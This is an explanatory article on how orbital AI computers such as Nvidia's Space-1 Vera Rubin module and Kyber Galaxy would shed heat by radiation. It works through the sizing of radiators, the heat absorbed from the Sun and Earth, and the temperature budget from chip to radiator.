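# Cooling Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin Module in orbit by radiation alone

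## What did Nvidia announce, and what did it say was unsolved?

On 16 March 2026, the American chip company Nvidia announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a satellite computer that it intends to put modern AI data center hardware into orbit. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and a satellite's only lasting way to get rid of heat is to radiate it as infrared light. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the module, he said the company still had to work out the cooling. In December 2026, Nvidia and the rocket and satellite company SpaceX presented Kyber Galaxy, a much larger system for orbit, and outlined how it would shed its heat.

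A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but GPUs now do most of the computation for training and running AI models. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that directs them and runs ordinary programs. A rack is a cabinet, usually a bit taller than a person, that holds a stack of computers and their power and cooling connections. Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack that links 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs tightly enough for software to treat them as one machine. "Vera Rubin", named after the astronomer, is Nvidia's 2026 generation of hardware, with a CPU called Vera and a GPU called Rubin.

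Low Earth orbit extends to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground, and a satellite there circles the planet in roughly one and a half to two hours. An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose main job is computing. Nvidia's *Space Computing*, an undated web page from before the December launch, defined such data centers as satellites with GPU-class hardware that process AI workloads in space, so that they need not send raw data to Earth. That definition includes a satellite that analyzes its own photographs. SpaceX has a more demanding use in mind, in which satellites answer requests from people on the ground and beam the results back. Both uses are mostly inference, which means running a finished AI model rather than training it, but the second needs far more hardware and therefore produces far more heat.

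Heat moves by conduction, convection and radiation. Conduction carries heat through matter or between things that touch, such as a hot chip and a metal plate pressed against it. Convection carries heat in a moving fluid, such as air blown by a fan or water driven by a pump. Radiation carries heat as electromagnetic waves, which every object gives off and which need no matter to travel through. At the temperatures of working electronics, these waves are mostly infrared.

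A data center on the ground sheds heat almost entirely by conduction and convection. In the ground version of the NVL72, heat passes from the chips into liquid, which carries it out of the building. Nvidia designed the rack to accept liquid as warm as 45 °C, so operators can cool the liquid without refrigeration by using dry coolers, which are banks of finned pipes with fans that blow outdoor air across them. A satellite can't shed heat this way because it has no surrounding air to absorb it.

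### The announcement of 16 March

Huang spent about 43 seconds on the subject in a keynote of two hours and 19 minutes at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference in San Jose. Most of the detail is in the press release that Nvidia (2026) issued the same day. It describes a module with closely integrated CPUs and GPUs for spacecraft with tight limits on size, mass and power, and it lists orbital data centers, satellite image analysis and autonomous spacecraft as uses. Malay Mail's *Nvidia wants to put AI data centres in orbit* (2026) described the module as a building block for data centers in space. By then, the startup Starcloud had already launched an Nvidia GPU, in late 2025, and smaller Nvidia processors were running on other satellites.

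Nvidia gave one performance figure for the module, saying that each of its Rubin GPUs has up to 25 times the computing power of an H100, the data center GPU it introduced in 2022, when running AI models in space. Nvidia did not explain how it arrived at the number, but published chip speeds give the same ratio. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026) gives the Rubin GPU's speed as 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion calculations a second, in a compact 4-bit number format. An H100 peaks at about 2 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes the Rubin GPU about 25 times as fast. If Nvidia's figure comes from this comparison, it describes a Rubin GPU running at the top speed it reaches on the ground, and so presumably giving off as much heat as it does there. A satellite designer could not use it to work out what speed the chip could sustain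 with a radiator of a given size.

The release has no figures for the module's power draw, mass or operating temperature, all of which a designer would need to design a cooling system. The power draw roughly equals the heat to be removed. The temperature the chips can tolerate limits how hot the radiator can run, and a hotter radiator sheds more heat from the same area. The module and its cooling hardware must together stay within the mass the rocket can lift. PC Perspective's *GTC In Spaaaaace! The Space-1 Vera Rubin Module* (2026) contrasts the lack of detail about the module with the rest of the keynote, which gave many details about the Vera Rubin systems for use on Earth.

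Even the number of processors is a guess. SiliconANGLE said the picture behind Huang seemed to show two Vera Rubin chips. Each combines two Rubin GPUs with one Vera CPU, so the module would have four GPUs and two CPUs. SiliconANGLE suggested that the two chips may be there for lockstep processing, in which both do the same work and compare answers. Some spacecraft use this to guard against calculation errors caused by energetic particles. Nvidia has not said that the module does this. If it did, the second chip would add heat for the satellite to shed without adding useful output.

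Nvidia's release lists the company's smaller space processors, IGX Thor and Jetson Orin, as available now and the module as available "at a later date". Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA's Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) reported that Nvidia expected the module to be available later in the year. The release does not promise this, and in its small print Nvidia reserves the right to offer products on a "when-and-if-available basis". Of the company heads Nvidia quoted in support, only Baiju Bhatt of the solar power startup Aetherflux mentioned the Space-1 module by name.

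### What Huang said about cooling

News outlets quoted the remark differently. BizTech Magazine (2026) reports Huang as saying that in space there is no conduction and no convection, only radiation. Shein (2026), in *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers*, omits conduction. Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote reads "there's no connection, there's no convection, there's just radiation". Huang then says "we have to figure out how to, um, cool these systems" and adds that many great engineers are working on it. "Connection" is almost certainly a mishearing of "conduction", since the transcript has similar errors, such as "Reuben" for "Rubin", and SiliconANGLE's same-day report also has "conduction".

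A few sentences earlier, Huang had said that Thor, one of the smaller processors, is "radiation approved". He was using "radiation" in a different sense, to mean the fast particles from the Sun and deep space that disrupt electronics. A chip can be well protected against these particles and still overheat.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. Conduction works in orbit as it does on Earth wherever solid parts touch, and SiliconANGLE notes that satellites routinely move heat between components through devices made of materials such as copper. Convection also works if a pump or fan moves the fluid. On Earth, warm air or water rises because it weighs less than the cooler fluid around it, but in orbit everything is weightless, so the warm fluid stays where it is. A pumped liquid loop can take heat away from a chip in a satellite much as it does in a rack on the ground.

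Huang's sentence correctly describes only the last step, in which heat leaves the spacecraft. In a liquid-cooled satellite, heat conducts from the chip into a metal plate, pumped liquid carries it to a radiator, and it then conducts through the radiator's skin. At the outer surface there is practically no gas to carry the heat away, so it has to leave as infrared light. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason. Cold surroundings cool an object quickly only if there is something in between to carry the heat, so the cold of space doesn't make cooling easy.

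Besides radiating heat, a spacecraft can shed it by boiling off water and venting the vapor, as the Space Shuttle did and spacesuits do. ITdaily's *Nvidia wants to launch Vera Rubin into space* calls evaporation "completely out of the question" for the module. That is right in practice for a computer that has to run for years, because the satellite can't recover the water it uses.

ITdaily also argued that it is hard to call the hardware space-ready before someone has solved the cooling. That is a fair comment on the product, but Huang's remark did not mean that nobody knows how to cool a spacecraft. Satellites have always radiated away their waste heat. Data center chips are harder to cool this way because they produce a lot of heat in a small space, and the radiator has to be light enough to launch. Huang did not say which part of this, if any, the engineers were stuck on.

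### From Space-1 to Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia kept the module in its catalog for some months. The *Space Computing* page lists it as one of four products, the one for orbital data centers, and repeats the figure of 25 times an H100.

On August 24, Nvidia (2026) announced that SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business behind the chatbot Grok, would base its first Starmind satellite on an "optimized" Vera Rubin NVL72. Starmind is SpaceX's planned family of AI satellites, and Starmind AI1 is the first design. The NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs, whereas the Space-1 module appeared to have four in the keynote picture. The two companies said they were adapting the rack to orbit while keeping the same architecture and software as on the ground. The release lists "thermal management" among the constraints that differ dramatically from those of an ordinary data center, but it gives no cooling design.

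The release does not mention Space-1 either. Reporters made the connection, as when Techstrong IT's article on the joint satellite cited the Space-1 module's performance as if it were relevant to Starmind. The same article reported that SpaceX had asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million orbital data center satellites, at altitudes of about 500 to 2,000 kilometers. The company planned to test prototypes in 2027 and start mass production in 2028. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026) put the first launch in late 2027.

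On 1 December, at a GTC event in Washington, Nvidia (2026) introduced the space version of the NVL72 under the name Kyber Galaxy. Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president in charge of large-scale computing, and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, both said that their companies had designed it together. The two companies also intend it to become a reference architecture that other space companies can build from. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*, the first system is due to launch with SpaceX in 2027. Nvidia claims, as quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*, that it packs the computing of the ground system into a third of the size. The smaller system is easier to fit into a spacecraft, but the same heat now comes out of a third of the space.

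Kyber Galaxy is a 72-GPU system, although in the March keynote "Kyber" meant a ground-based rack design that links 144 GPUs. The 72-GPU system in that keynote used an older rack called Oberon.

Nvidia has not said what became of the Space-1 name. Its current product page no longer lists the module. It instead lists Kyber Galaxy in two classes, one with the performance of an NVL72 and the other with that of an NVL4. The number in each name is the GPU count, so an NVL4 has four GPUs, the same as two Vera Rubin chips combined. The smaller Kyber Galaxy may well be the Space-1 module under a new name, but the match rests on one outlet's reading of a keynote picture, and Nvidia could equally have dropped the first design and started again with SpaceX.

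### Who has to provide the cooling

Nvidia's tone about heat also changed between March and December. In March, Nvidia presented cooling by radiation as a problem for its engineers to solve. Its current product page lists "radiative cooling" alongside abundant solar power as an attraction of orbit. SpaceX goes further on *STARMIND*, its page about the satellites, where it advertises "superior cooling" and says that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space", with no need for the chillers, towers and fans of a data center on the ground. That argument concerns the electricity used for cooling, where orbit may have an advantage, and doesn't address the size and weight of the radiators.

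On its product page, Nvidia says it will provide the computing systems, while its partners provide "the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications, and launch operations". Tangermann, however, took the December announcement's mention of liquid loops and deployable radiators to mean that Nvidia had come up with its own cooling system. Starmind's partner is SpaceX, which helped design the computer and can fit the computer and cooling system together. SpaceX also describes its satellites as open to AI chips from any vendor, so it has reason to build a cooling system that does not depend on Nvidia's hardware.

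Nvidia does not say on the page which parts of the cooling system it would supply. On the ground, the rack comes with the metal plates that take heat from the chips, and the building's owner supplies the cool liquid and disposes of the warm liquid. If the same division applies in orbit, Nvidia would deliver a computer with an inlet and an outlet for coolant, and the satellite's builder would have to provide the radiator and answer the question Huang raised in March.

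## How much radiator does each kilowatt need?

In low Earth orbit, a flat panel that radiates from both faces at 45 °C needs a little over one square meter to shed a kilowatt of computer heat, provided it stays out of direct sunlight. At 20 °C it needs about 1.6 square meters, and at 80 °C about 0.7. The calculation uses only the Stefan-Boltzmann law and a few numbers about the panel's surface, the Sun and Earth, so readers can check a published radiator size with a pocket calculator.

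### The radiation law

NASA's guide to thermal control for small spacecraft starts from an energy balance. Heat flows in from the Sun, from the planet and from the onboard electronics. The spacecraft radiates some of it away and stores the rest by warming up. A computer that runs steadily soon reaches a constant temperature. From then on it stores nothing more, and the radiator has to shed everything that comes in:

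Q = A × (εσT⁴ − q)

Solving for the area gives:

A = Q ÷ (εσT⁴ − q)

- Q is the computer's waste heat, in watts.
- A is the radiating area, in square meters. A panel with two free faces has two square meters of radiating area for every square meter of panel.
- ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. It is the same for every material.
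- T is the temperature of the radiating surface in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15.
- q is the absorbed heat, meaning the heat that each square meter takes in from the Sun and Earth, in watts.

The term εσT⁴, from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, is the heat a surface radiates per square meter. Subtracting q leaves the heat flux available for cooling the computer.

Conduction and convection carry heat in proportion to a temperature difference, but the heat a surface radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, T. A hotter surface emits more photons, the packets of energy that make up light, and each photon carries more energy on average. The number of photons grows with T³ and their average energy with T, so the total energy grows with T⁴. NASA's *Introduction to On-Orbit Thermal Environments*, a lesson for thermal engineers, derives the same result from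 Planck's law, the formula for how much energy a perfect emitter radiates at each wavelength. Adding up that energy over all wavelengths gives a constant multiplied by T⁴.

Going from 20 to 80 °C raises the absolute temperature by only 20%, from 293 to 353 kelvins, but it more than doubles the radiated heat. With an emissivity of 0.9 and no absorbed heat, one face of a radiator performs as follows:

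| Surface temperature | Heat flux from one face | Radiating area for 1 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 377 W/m² | 2.7 m² |
| 45 °C | 523 W/m² | 1.9 m² |
| 60 °C | 629 W/m² | 1.6 m² |
| 80 °C | 794 W/m² | 1.3 m² |

An emissivity of 0.9 is realistic. According to *Spacecraft Thermal Control Handbook, Volume I*, most radiators have finishes with an emissivity above 0.8, such as white paint, quartz mirrors or silvered Teflon. At 0.8, every flux in the table would be a ninth lower.

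The GPU limits how hot the radiator can run. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study, puts the practical ceiling for the coolant at about 40 to 60 °C. Modern GPUs start throttling, or slowing down to reduce their power draw and heat, at around 83 to 85 °C, and the coolant has to be well below that to draw heat out of them. The panel's surface is a little cooler than the coolant, so an ordinary GPU with a simple coolant loop can't reach the temperature in the 80 °C row.

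A data center satellite can run its radiators warmer than the International Space Station does. The station's ammonia coolant leaves its radiators at about −40 °C, and Forethought calculates that panels at 20 to 40 °C would shed 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square meter, which matches the T⁴ law. But the station's radiators are coldest where the coolant leaves, so the average gain would be smaller.

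### Heat from the Sun and Earth

A radiator in low Earth orbit absorbs direct sunlight, sunlight that Earth reflects, and Earth's infrared radiation. How much it absorbs depends mainly on where it points.

Direct sunlight is the strongest of these, delivering an average of 1,367 watts to each square meter that faces the Sun. This varies from 1,322 to 1,414 watts over the year because Earth's distance from the Sun changes. The surface absorbs only a fraction of that sunlight, called its solar absorptivity. NASA's small-spacecraft guide lists values of 0.07 to 0.09 for new silvered Teflon, but coatings darken in orbit, so a careful designer uses a higher value. At 0.2, a panel facing the Sun absorbs 273 watts per square meter, more than half of what the same face radiates at 45 °C.

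The remedy is to turn the panel edge-on to the sun. In the lecture *ENAE 691 Satellite Design Thermal Control*, NASA engineer Cottingham (2023) multiplies the panel's area by the cosine of the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the panel. When the panel is exactly edge-on, that angle is 90 degrees, its cosine is zero, and direct sunlight adds no heat. The pointing does not have to be perfect, since a panel ten degrees off absorbs about 47 watts per square meter on its sunlit face.

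Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. When a satellite is 600 kilometers above the middle of the day side, this reflected light delivers about 340 watts to each square meter of surface facing the ground. A surface with an absorptivity of 0.2 absorbs 68 of those watts. The load is much smaller in a dawn-dusk orbit, a low orbit that follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight almost all the time. The ground below the satellite is then at sunrise or sunset, so sunlight hits it at a shallow angle and is spread over a larger area. NASA's simplified formula gives zero there, but the true value is a few watts because part of the ground within view is in fuller daylight.

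Earth's infrared is weaker than sunlight but harder to avoid. Earth absorbs 70% of the sunlight that reaches it and emits that energy as infrared. It collects sunlight over a disk but emits infrared from a whole sphere, which has four times the area, so each square meter of Earth emits about 1,367 × 0.7 ÷ 4 = 239 watts.

No ordinary radiator coating can keep out Earth's infrared, which falls in the same wavelength range as the radiator's own emission. At any given wavelength, a surface absorbs as well as it emits, so a panel with an emissivity of 0.9 absorbs 90% of the infrared that reaches it from Earth. White paint can reflect sunlight and still radiate well because sunlight lies at shorter wavelengths. More than 98% of the Sun's energy arrives at wavelengths below 4 micrometers, while an object at room temperature emits more than 99% of its energy above that.

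The designer can change the view factor, the fraction of the radiation leaving the panel that lands on Earth. Multiplying this fraction by Earth's 239 watts per square meter gives the infrared that falls on each square meter of the panel. For a face pointing straight down, NASA gives the view factor as (R ÷ (R + h))², where R is Earth's radius and h is the altitude. At 600 kilometers it is 0.84, so the face receives 200 watts per square meter and absorbs 180.

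Turning the panel edge-on to Earth as well cuts the view factor to 0.25 and the absorbed infrared to about 54 watts per square meter of face. Each face still receives some infrared because Earth covers about 30% of the full sphere of sky around a satellite at this altitude, and half of Earth's disk is in front of each face. The view factor decreases with altitude. NASA's *Earth Orbit Environmental Heating*, a guideline for checking such calculations by hand, gives 0.19 for the same orientation at 1,000 kilometers, where 46 watts fall on each square meter.

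A flat panel can be edge-on to the Sun and Earth at the same time, since a single plane always contains both directions. A dawn-dusk orbit makes this fairly easy because it keeps the beta angle, which is the angle between the Sun's direction and the plane of the orbit, large. The Sun then stays well off to one side of the satellite's path, so a radiator whose faces point forward and backward along that path is roughly edge-on to both. A large beta angle also suits the solar panels. The *NASA Passive Thermal Control Engineering Guidebook* (Liles and Amundsen, 2024) explains that a satellite spends less time in Earth's shadow as the angle grows, and none above a critical value. The beta angle drifts with the seasons, so the satellite or the panel has to turn to stay edge-on.

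Heat from the rest of the satellite can reduce the benefit of this arrangement. Cottingham gives the example of warm solar arrays heating the sides of a spacecraft. Suppose a solar array at 60 °C, with an emissivity of 0.9, fills a tenth of a radiator's view. The radiator would absorb about 57 watts per square meter from the array, slightly more than it absorbs from Earth in the edge-on position.

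Earth's infrared also varies from place to place. In NASA's extreme cases for steeply inclined orbits, it reaches 350 watts per square meter averaged over 16 seconds, but less than 250 averaged over 90 minutes, about one orbit. A light panel can heat up quickly enough for the short peaks to warm it. At 350 watts per square meter, the edge-on panel would absorb 78 watts per square meter instead of 54, which is tolerable for a radiator shedding several hundred.

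### One kilowatt, worked through

By Cottingham's figures, most Earth-observing satellites give off between 500 and 2,000 watts, so one kilowatt is a normal load for a whole spacecraft. In this example, a computer gives off one kilowatt in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometers. Its radiator is at 45 °C, has an emissivity of 0.9 and stays edge-on to the Sun and Earth. Each square meter of face absorbs 54 watts of Earth's infrared, or 60 watts in total with a small allowance for reflected sunlight.

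The absolute temperature is 318.15 kelvins, and its fourth power is about 1.025 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying by σ gives 581 watts per square meter for a perfect emitter, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 523. Subtracting the 60 watts per square meter of absorbed heat leaves 463. Each kilowatt therefore needs 1,000 ÷ 463 = 2.16 square meters of radiating area, which a panel of 1.08 square meters provides if both faces are free to radiate.

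Mounting the same radiator flat against the satellite's body doubles the panel area it needs, because only one face can radiate to space. Turning a two-faced panel broadside to the Sun adds less area, because the shaded face still works normally. The sunlit face sheds 190 watts of computer heat per square meter and the shaded face 463, so each kilowatt needs about 1.5 square meters of panel.

Pointing one face at Earth and the other at deep space reduces cooling even less. The lower face absorbs 180 watts of infrared per square meter and the upper face absorbs none, so the panel loses only about 7% of its cooling compared with the edge-on position. A designer might well accept that loss for a simpler satellite.

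The panel area needed is proportional to the heat load. Under the same conditions, a 100-kilowatt load needs 108 square meters of panel, or about 10 by 11 meters.

A radiator that is too small warms up until it sheds the full load. With half a square meter of panel instead of 1.08, the one-kilowatt computer would heat the radiator's surface to about 106 °C. The chips would have to be even hotter for heat to flow out of them, and they would throttle or shut down long before reaching that temperature. The maximum chip temperature therefore determines how large the radiator must be.

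### Why the cold of space helps so little

Empty space has a temperature of about 3 kelvins, or −270 °C. But Ariel Ekblaw, a co-founder of the space construction startup Rendezvous Robotics, told Axios (*How data centers in space could become a reality*, 2026) that space is not cold in the way people commonly imagine.

A radiator near Earth also absorbs heat from its surroundings. NASA's guideline on orbital heating expresses this as an equivalent sink temperature. This is the temperature of a single imaginary surface that would send the panel as much heat as everything around it does. It is −88 °C for the edge-on radiator in the example and about 11 °C for a face turned to the Sun, so a sunlit radiator at 20 °C would hardly cool anything.

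Even if the surroundings were at 3 kelvins, the example radiator would shed only 13% more heat, 523 watts per square meter instead of 463. Colder surroundings reduce the heat a radiator absorbs but don't increase the heat it emits, which depends on its own temperature. Warm surroundings make a bigger difference. In Cottingham's lecture, a black plate at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.86 sheds 140 watts per square meter to surroundings at 0 °C. The same formula gives 411 watts to empty space. Most of that gain comes well before the surroundings approach 3 kelvins, and a radiator that is edge-on to the Sun and Earth already has it. Warming the panel from 45 to 60 °C would increase the heat shed by more than removing the Sun and Earth altogether.

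Per square meter, the example radiator sheds about four times as much heat in orbit as a surface at 45 °C would lose by convection to still air in a room at 20 °C. Cottingham uses 5 watts per square meter per degree as a typical figure for convection in still air, which gives a loss of 125 watts per square meter for that surface.

Data centers on the ground use fans and pumps rather than still air, though, so an engineer who needs more cooling can move the fluid faster. Engineers can also fit a large metal surface into a small box by folding it into closely spaced fins, since air passes between them. In a vacuum, closely spaced fins mostly radiate into each other, and only the radiation that escapes through the gaps removes heat. Folding the surface therefore gains little, and a radiator has to spread out flat. The difficulty of cooling in orbit lies more in the radiator's size, and in folding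 such a large panel into a rocket, than in temperature.

### Why published estimates differ

Cavalier (2025), in *Are Space-Based Orbital Data Centers the Next AI Compute Frontier?*, a note for the market research firm ABI Research, estimates that one H100 GPU needs roughly 1.1 square meters of radiator. The estimate for a DGX H100, Nvidia's ready-made computer with eight of these GPUs, is about 16 square meters. That is nearly twice the area for eight separate GPUs, because the computer's CPUs, memory, network hardware and fans also produce heat. Nvidia rates each H100 at up to 700 watts, or 5.6 kilowatts for eight, and the whole system at up to 10.2 kilowatts. Both estimates work out to about 640 watts per square meter, so they almost certainly come from the same calculation.

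The article *Why Orbital Data Centers Are Harder Than Silicon Valley Thinks* gives 80 square meters of radiator for a 40-kilowatt rack, or 500 watts per square meter, which is about a fifth less.

Cavalier names the Stefan-Boltzmann law but gives no temperature, emissivity or number of faces. Running the formula backward shows what each estimate would require, with an emissivity of 0.9 throughout:

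| Estimate | Heat per m² of radiator | Temperature if one face radiates and absorbs nothing | Temperature if two faces radiate and each absorbs 60 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier, H100 and DGX H100 | about 640 W/m² | 61 °C | 20 °C |
| 80 m² for a 40 kW rack | 500 W/m² | 41 °C | 6 °C |

If both estimates count a single face, a 20-degree difference in radiator temperature is enough to explain the gap. Absorbed sunlight is also enough, since a panel facing the Sun with a solar absorptivity of 0.1 takes in 137 watts per square meter, almost exactly the difference between the two estimates. An emissivity of 0.7 instead of 0.9 would also explain it. All three are plausible, and the published areas alone aren't enough to determine which is responsible.

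Whether an estimate counts one face of the panel or both matters more than any of this. If Cavalier's 16 square meters is the size of a panel with two free faces, that panel could shed about 18 kilowatts at 60 °C in the edge-on position, far more than the 10.2 kilowatts a DGX H100 produces. If the 16 square meters is the total radiating area, the panel need only be 8 square meters. Based on the worked example, at 45 °C the DGX H100 would need about 11 square meters of two-faced panel and the 40-kilowatt rack about 43. Both published figures are larger, but less than twice as large.

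Forethought argues that cooling looks prohibitive in first-pass estimates but manageable on closer analysis. The study's radiator area per kilowatt is small in large part because it assumes that the panels run warm and radiate from both sides. Its optimism is reasonable as far as area goes. About a square meter per kilowatt is large for a computer, but the solar array for the same computer is even larger. Cavalier allows 33 square meters of solar panels for the DGX H100, about twice the area of the radiator.

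Semiconductor Engineering's *Orbital Data Centers Are Souped-Up Satellites* mistakenly gives 33 square meters of solar panels and 16 of radiator for 100 Nvidia GPUs. Those are Cavalier's areas for a machine with eight GPUs, probably because "H100" was miscopied as "100". A hundred H100s at full power would give off 70 kilowatts of heat. A 16-square-meter radiator would have to run at more than 180 °C to shed that, even with both faces free to radiate. The solar panels couldn't supply that much power anyway, since only 45 kilowatts of sunlight fall on 33 square meters and no solar cell converts all of it.

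## How does heat get from the chip to the radiator?

Heat flows only from warmer to cooler, so the temperature has to fall at every step between a GPU's transistors and the outside of the radiator. If the coolant is as warm as Nvidia allows on the ground, the chip would be at up to about 85 °C and the radiator surface at about 45 °C. For the edge-on radiator in the one-kilowatt example, each degree lost between the chip and the radiator surface adds about 1.4% to the area it needs.

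### From silicon to surface

Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, writes the chip's temperature as the radiator's temperature plus a series of drops, one each for the package, the cold plate, the coolant loop and the radiator panel. A short form of the same budget is:

T(chip) = T(radiator) + Q × R

Q is the heat in watts and R is the thermal resistance of the path, meaning the number of degrees the temperature drops along it per watt. Resistances in a row add up, as they do in an electrical circuit. If an H100 giving off 700 watts has a resistance of 0.04 °C per watt between its transistors and the coolant, the transistors run 28 degrees hotter than the coolant.

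The heat starts in a very thin layer of transistors on one face of the silicon. An H100's main chip covers about 8 square centimeters, so at full power the heat leaves it at several hundred thousand watts per square meter. The example radiator sheds 463 watts per square meter, so the rest of the path has to spread the heat over an area more than a thousand times larger.

Heat conducts from the transistors through the silicon, then usually through a soft filler and a metal lid, and then through more filler into the cold plate. The fillers are necessary because even polished metal surfaces touch only at their high points. Air in the remaining gaps carries a little heat across on the ground, but in a vacuum the gaps carry almost none, so a dried-out or badly applied filler does more harm there. Inside the cold plate, the heat spreads into thin metal fins and passes into the liquid flowing between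 them.

The coolant enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C after collecting heat, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article on cooling the Rubin generation. It is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, a mild antifreeze. The flow needed equals the heat load divided by the product of the liquid's heat capacity and its temperature rise. Carrying 100 kilowatts with a rise of ten degrees takes about 2.6 kilograms a second.

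Turyshev calculates the pump's power as the pressure lost to friction multiplied by the volume pumped per second, divided by the pump's efficiency. If the loop loses two bars, twice atmospheric pressure, and the pump is 50% efficient, moving those 100 kilowatts of heat takes about one kilowatt. A faster flow would keep the coolant's temperature more even, but the pump's power rises steeply with flow. Halving the coolant's temperature rise to five degrees requires twice the flow, which roughly quadruples the friction, so the pump needs about eight kilowatts. With the outlet still at 55 °C, the radiator runs only 2.5 degrees warmer on average. It then needs about 3.5% less area per kilowatt of heat, but the extra pump power adds 7% to the heat it has to shed.

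At the radiator, heat passes from the liquid into the tube walls and then sideways into the thin metal sheet between the tubes, which acts as a fin. The sheet gets cooler with distance from the tubes, and the cooler parts radiate less heat. In *A Heat Pump for Space Applications* (2015), van Gerner, van Donk and colleagues calculated this temperature drop for a satellite panel meant to radiate 750 watts per square meter at an effective 100 °C. With tubes 20 centimeters apart and aluminum sheets 0.2 millimeters thick, the tubes would need to be at 150 °C. Sheets one millimeter thick would lower that to 110 °C but weigh five times as much. With tubes five centimeters apart, the drop was small even for the thin sheets.

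Close spacing works so well because the temperature drop grows with the square of the distance between tubes. Cutting the spacing to a quarter reduces the drop to about a sixteenth, but it requires four times as many tubes, each of which adds joints and a target for debris.

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes an orbital data center in which long cables, called tethers, connect many computing nodes, each with its own cooling. In each node, pumps push water through cold plates on the processors and then through thin aluminum tubes with graphite fins, while graphite sheets spread the heat across the panel. The water also runs through an aluminum housing around the electronics, where it helps shield them from energetic particles. In the preliminary design, each node sheds about two kilowatts of heat from a two-by-three-meter radiator and keeps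 its electronics at about 80 °C.

A six-square-meter panel is large for two kilowatts. At 45 °C, with both faces radiating, just over two square meters would be enough. If only one face radiates and the panel absorbs 60 watts per square meter, its surface would be at about 23 °C, nearly 60 degrees cooler than the electronics. The design has either a generous margin or a large temperature drop between the electronics and the panel.

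### How hot can the coolant run?

Coolant at 45 °C, which lets many data centers on the ground do without refrigeration, also allows a smaller radiator in orbit. If coolant enters the radiator at 55 °C and leaves at 45 °C, its average temperature is 50 °C. Assuming a five-degree drop across the tubes and fins, the radiator's surface is at 45 °C, as in the one-kilowatt example. If the chips needed coolant at 25 °C instead, the surface would be at about 25 °C and the radiator would need to be 35% larger.

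Coolant hotter than 45 °C would allow a smaller radiator, but it would also leave a smaller temperature difference between the chip and the radiator. Turyshev notes that a radiator at 350 kelvins is at 77 °C. GPUs start throttling at about 83 to 85 °C, according to Forethought, so at most eight degrees would be left to move heat from the chip to the radiator. Nvidia's coolant leaves the cold plates at 55 °C, some 30 degrees below the throttling threshold, and most of that difference is probably needed to get heat out of the chip package. Nvidia's article says that cold plates keep the devices within "validated operating limits" with 45 °C coolant, but it gives no temperature limit for the Rubin chip or its memory.

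The memory may reach its temperature limit before the processor does. A data center GPU has stacks of memory chips beside it in the same package, which store each bit as a small electric charge that they must refresh before it drains away. The charge drains faster when the memory is warmer, so many standard memory chips have to refresh twice as often above 85 °C, leaving less time to read and write data.

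Heat also makes transistors leak more current when they are supposed to be off. This leakage uses power without computing anything and produces more heat, which increases the leakage further. A satellite then needs a larger solar array and radiator. Hot circuits also tend to switch more slowly, so a signal may arrive too late for the next tick of the chip's clock unless the designer has left a margin.

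Higher temperatures can also shorten the chips' lifetime. *Assessing the Potential of Heat Pumps to Reduce the Radiator Size* (2023) cites a rule that the reliability of electronics halves with every ten-degree rise in operating temperature. The rule is crude, since different faults respond differently to heat, but it allows a rough comparison. Running the chips and everything downstream ten degrees hotter would shrink the example radiator by about 13%, which doesn't seem worth halving the reliability of chips that nobody can replace.

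An operator could instead run more chips at lower power. Halving each chip's power cuts the temperature difference between chip and coolant from 30 degrees to about 15, so the coolant can be 15 degrees warmer without making the chip hotter. The radiator's surface could then be at 60 °C, and it would need about a fifth less area per kilowatt. The satellite would have to carry more GPUs to do the same work, though a GPU at half power usually does more than half as much as it does at full power. The coolant would also be well above the temperature Nvidia has approved for its cold plates, pumps and hoses.

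### Heat pipes and pumped loops

A heat pipe is a sealed tube that contains a little liquid and its vapor. The liquid boils at the hot end, and the vapor flows to the cold end and condenses. A wick or fine grooves draw the liquid back by capillary action, as a paper towel soaks up water. The pipe needs no pump or power, and NASA's guide for small spacecraft associates this kind of passive cooling with low cost, weight and risk.

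Weightlessness helps a heat pipe because the capillary action that returns liquid to the hot end is weak, and on the ground gravity can hold the liquid at the cold end. According to the manufacturer Advanced Cooling Technologies, typical spacecraft radiators use aluminum heat pipes filled with ammonia and run below 70 °C. This temperature range covers what a GPU needs.

The problem with heat pipes is capacity, because an ordinary ammonia heat pipe carries only tens to a few hundred watts over a meter or two. Communications satellites get rid of 5 to 10 kilowatts with heat pipes by spreading their radio equipment over the backs of the radiator panels, so that many pipes share the load and each carries heat only a short distance. A 100-kilowatt computer would need 500 pipes carrying 200 watts each, all reaching into a machine the size of a cabinet or smaller.

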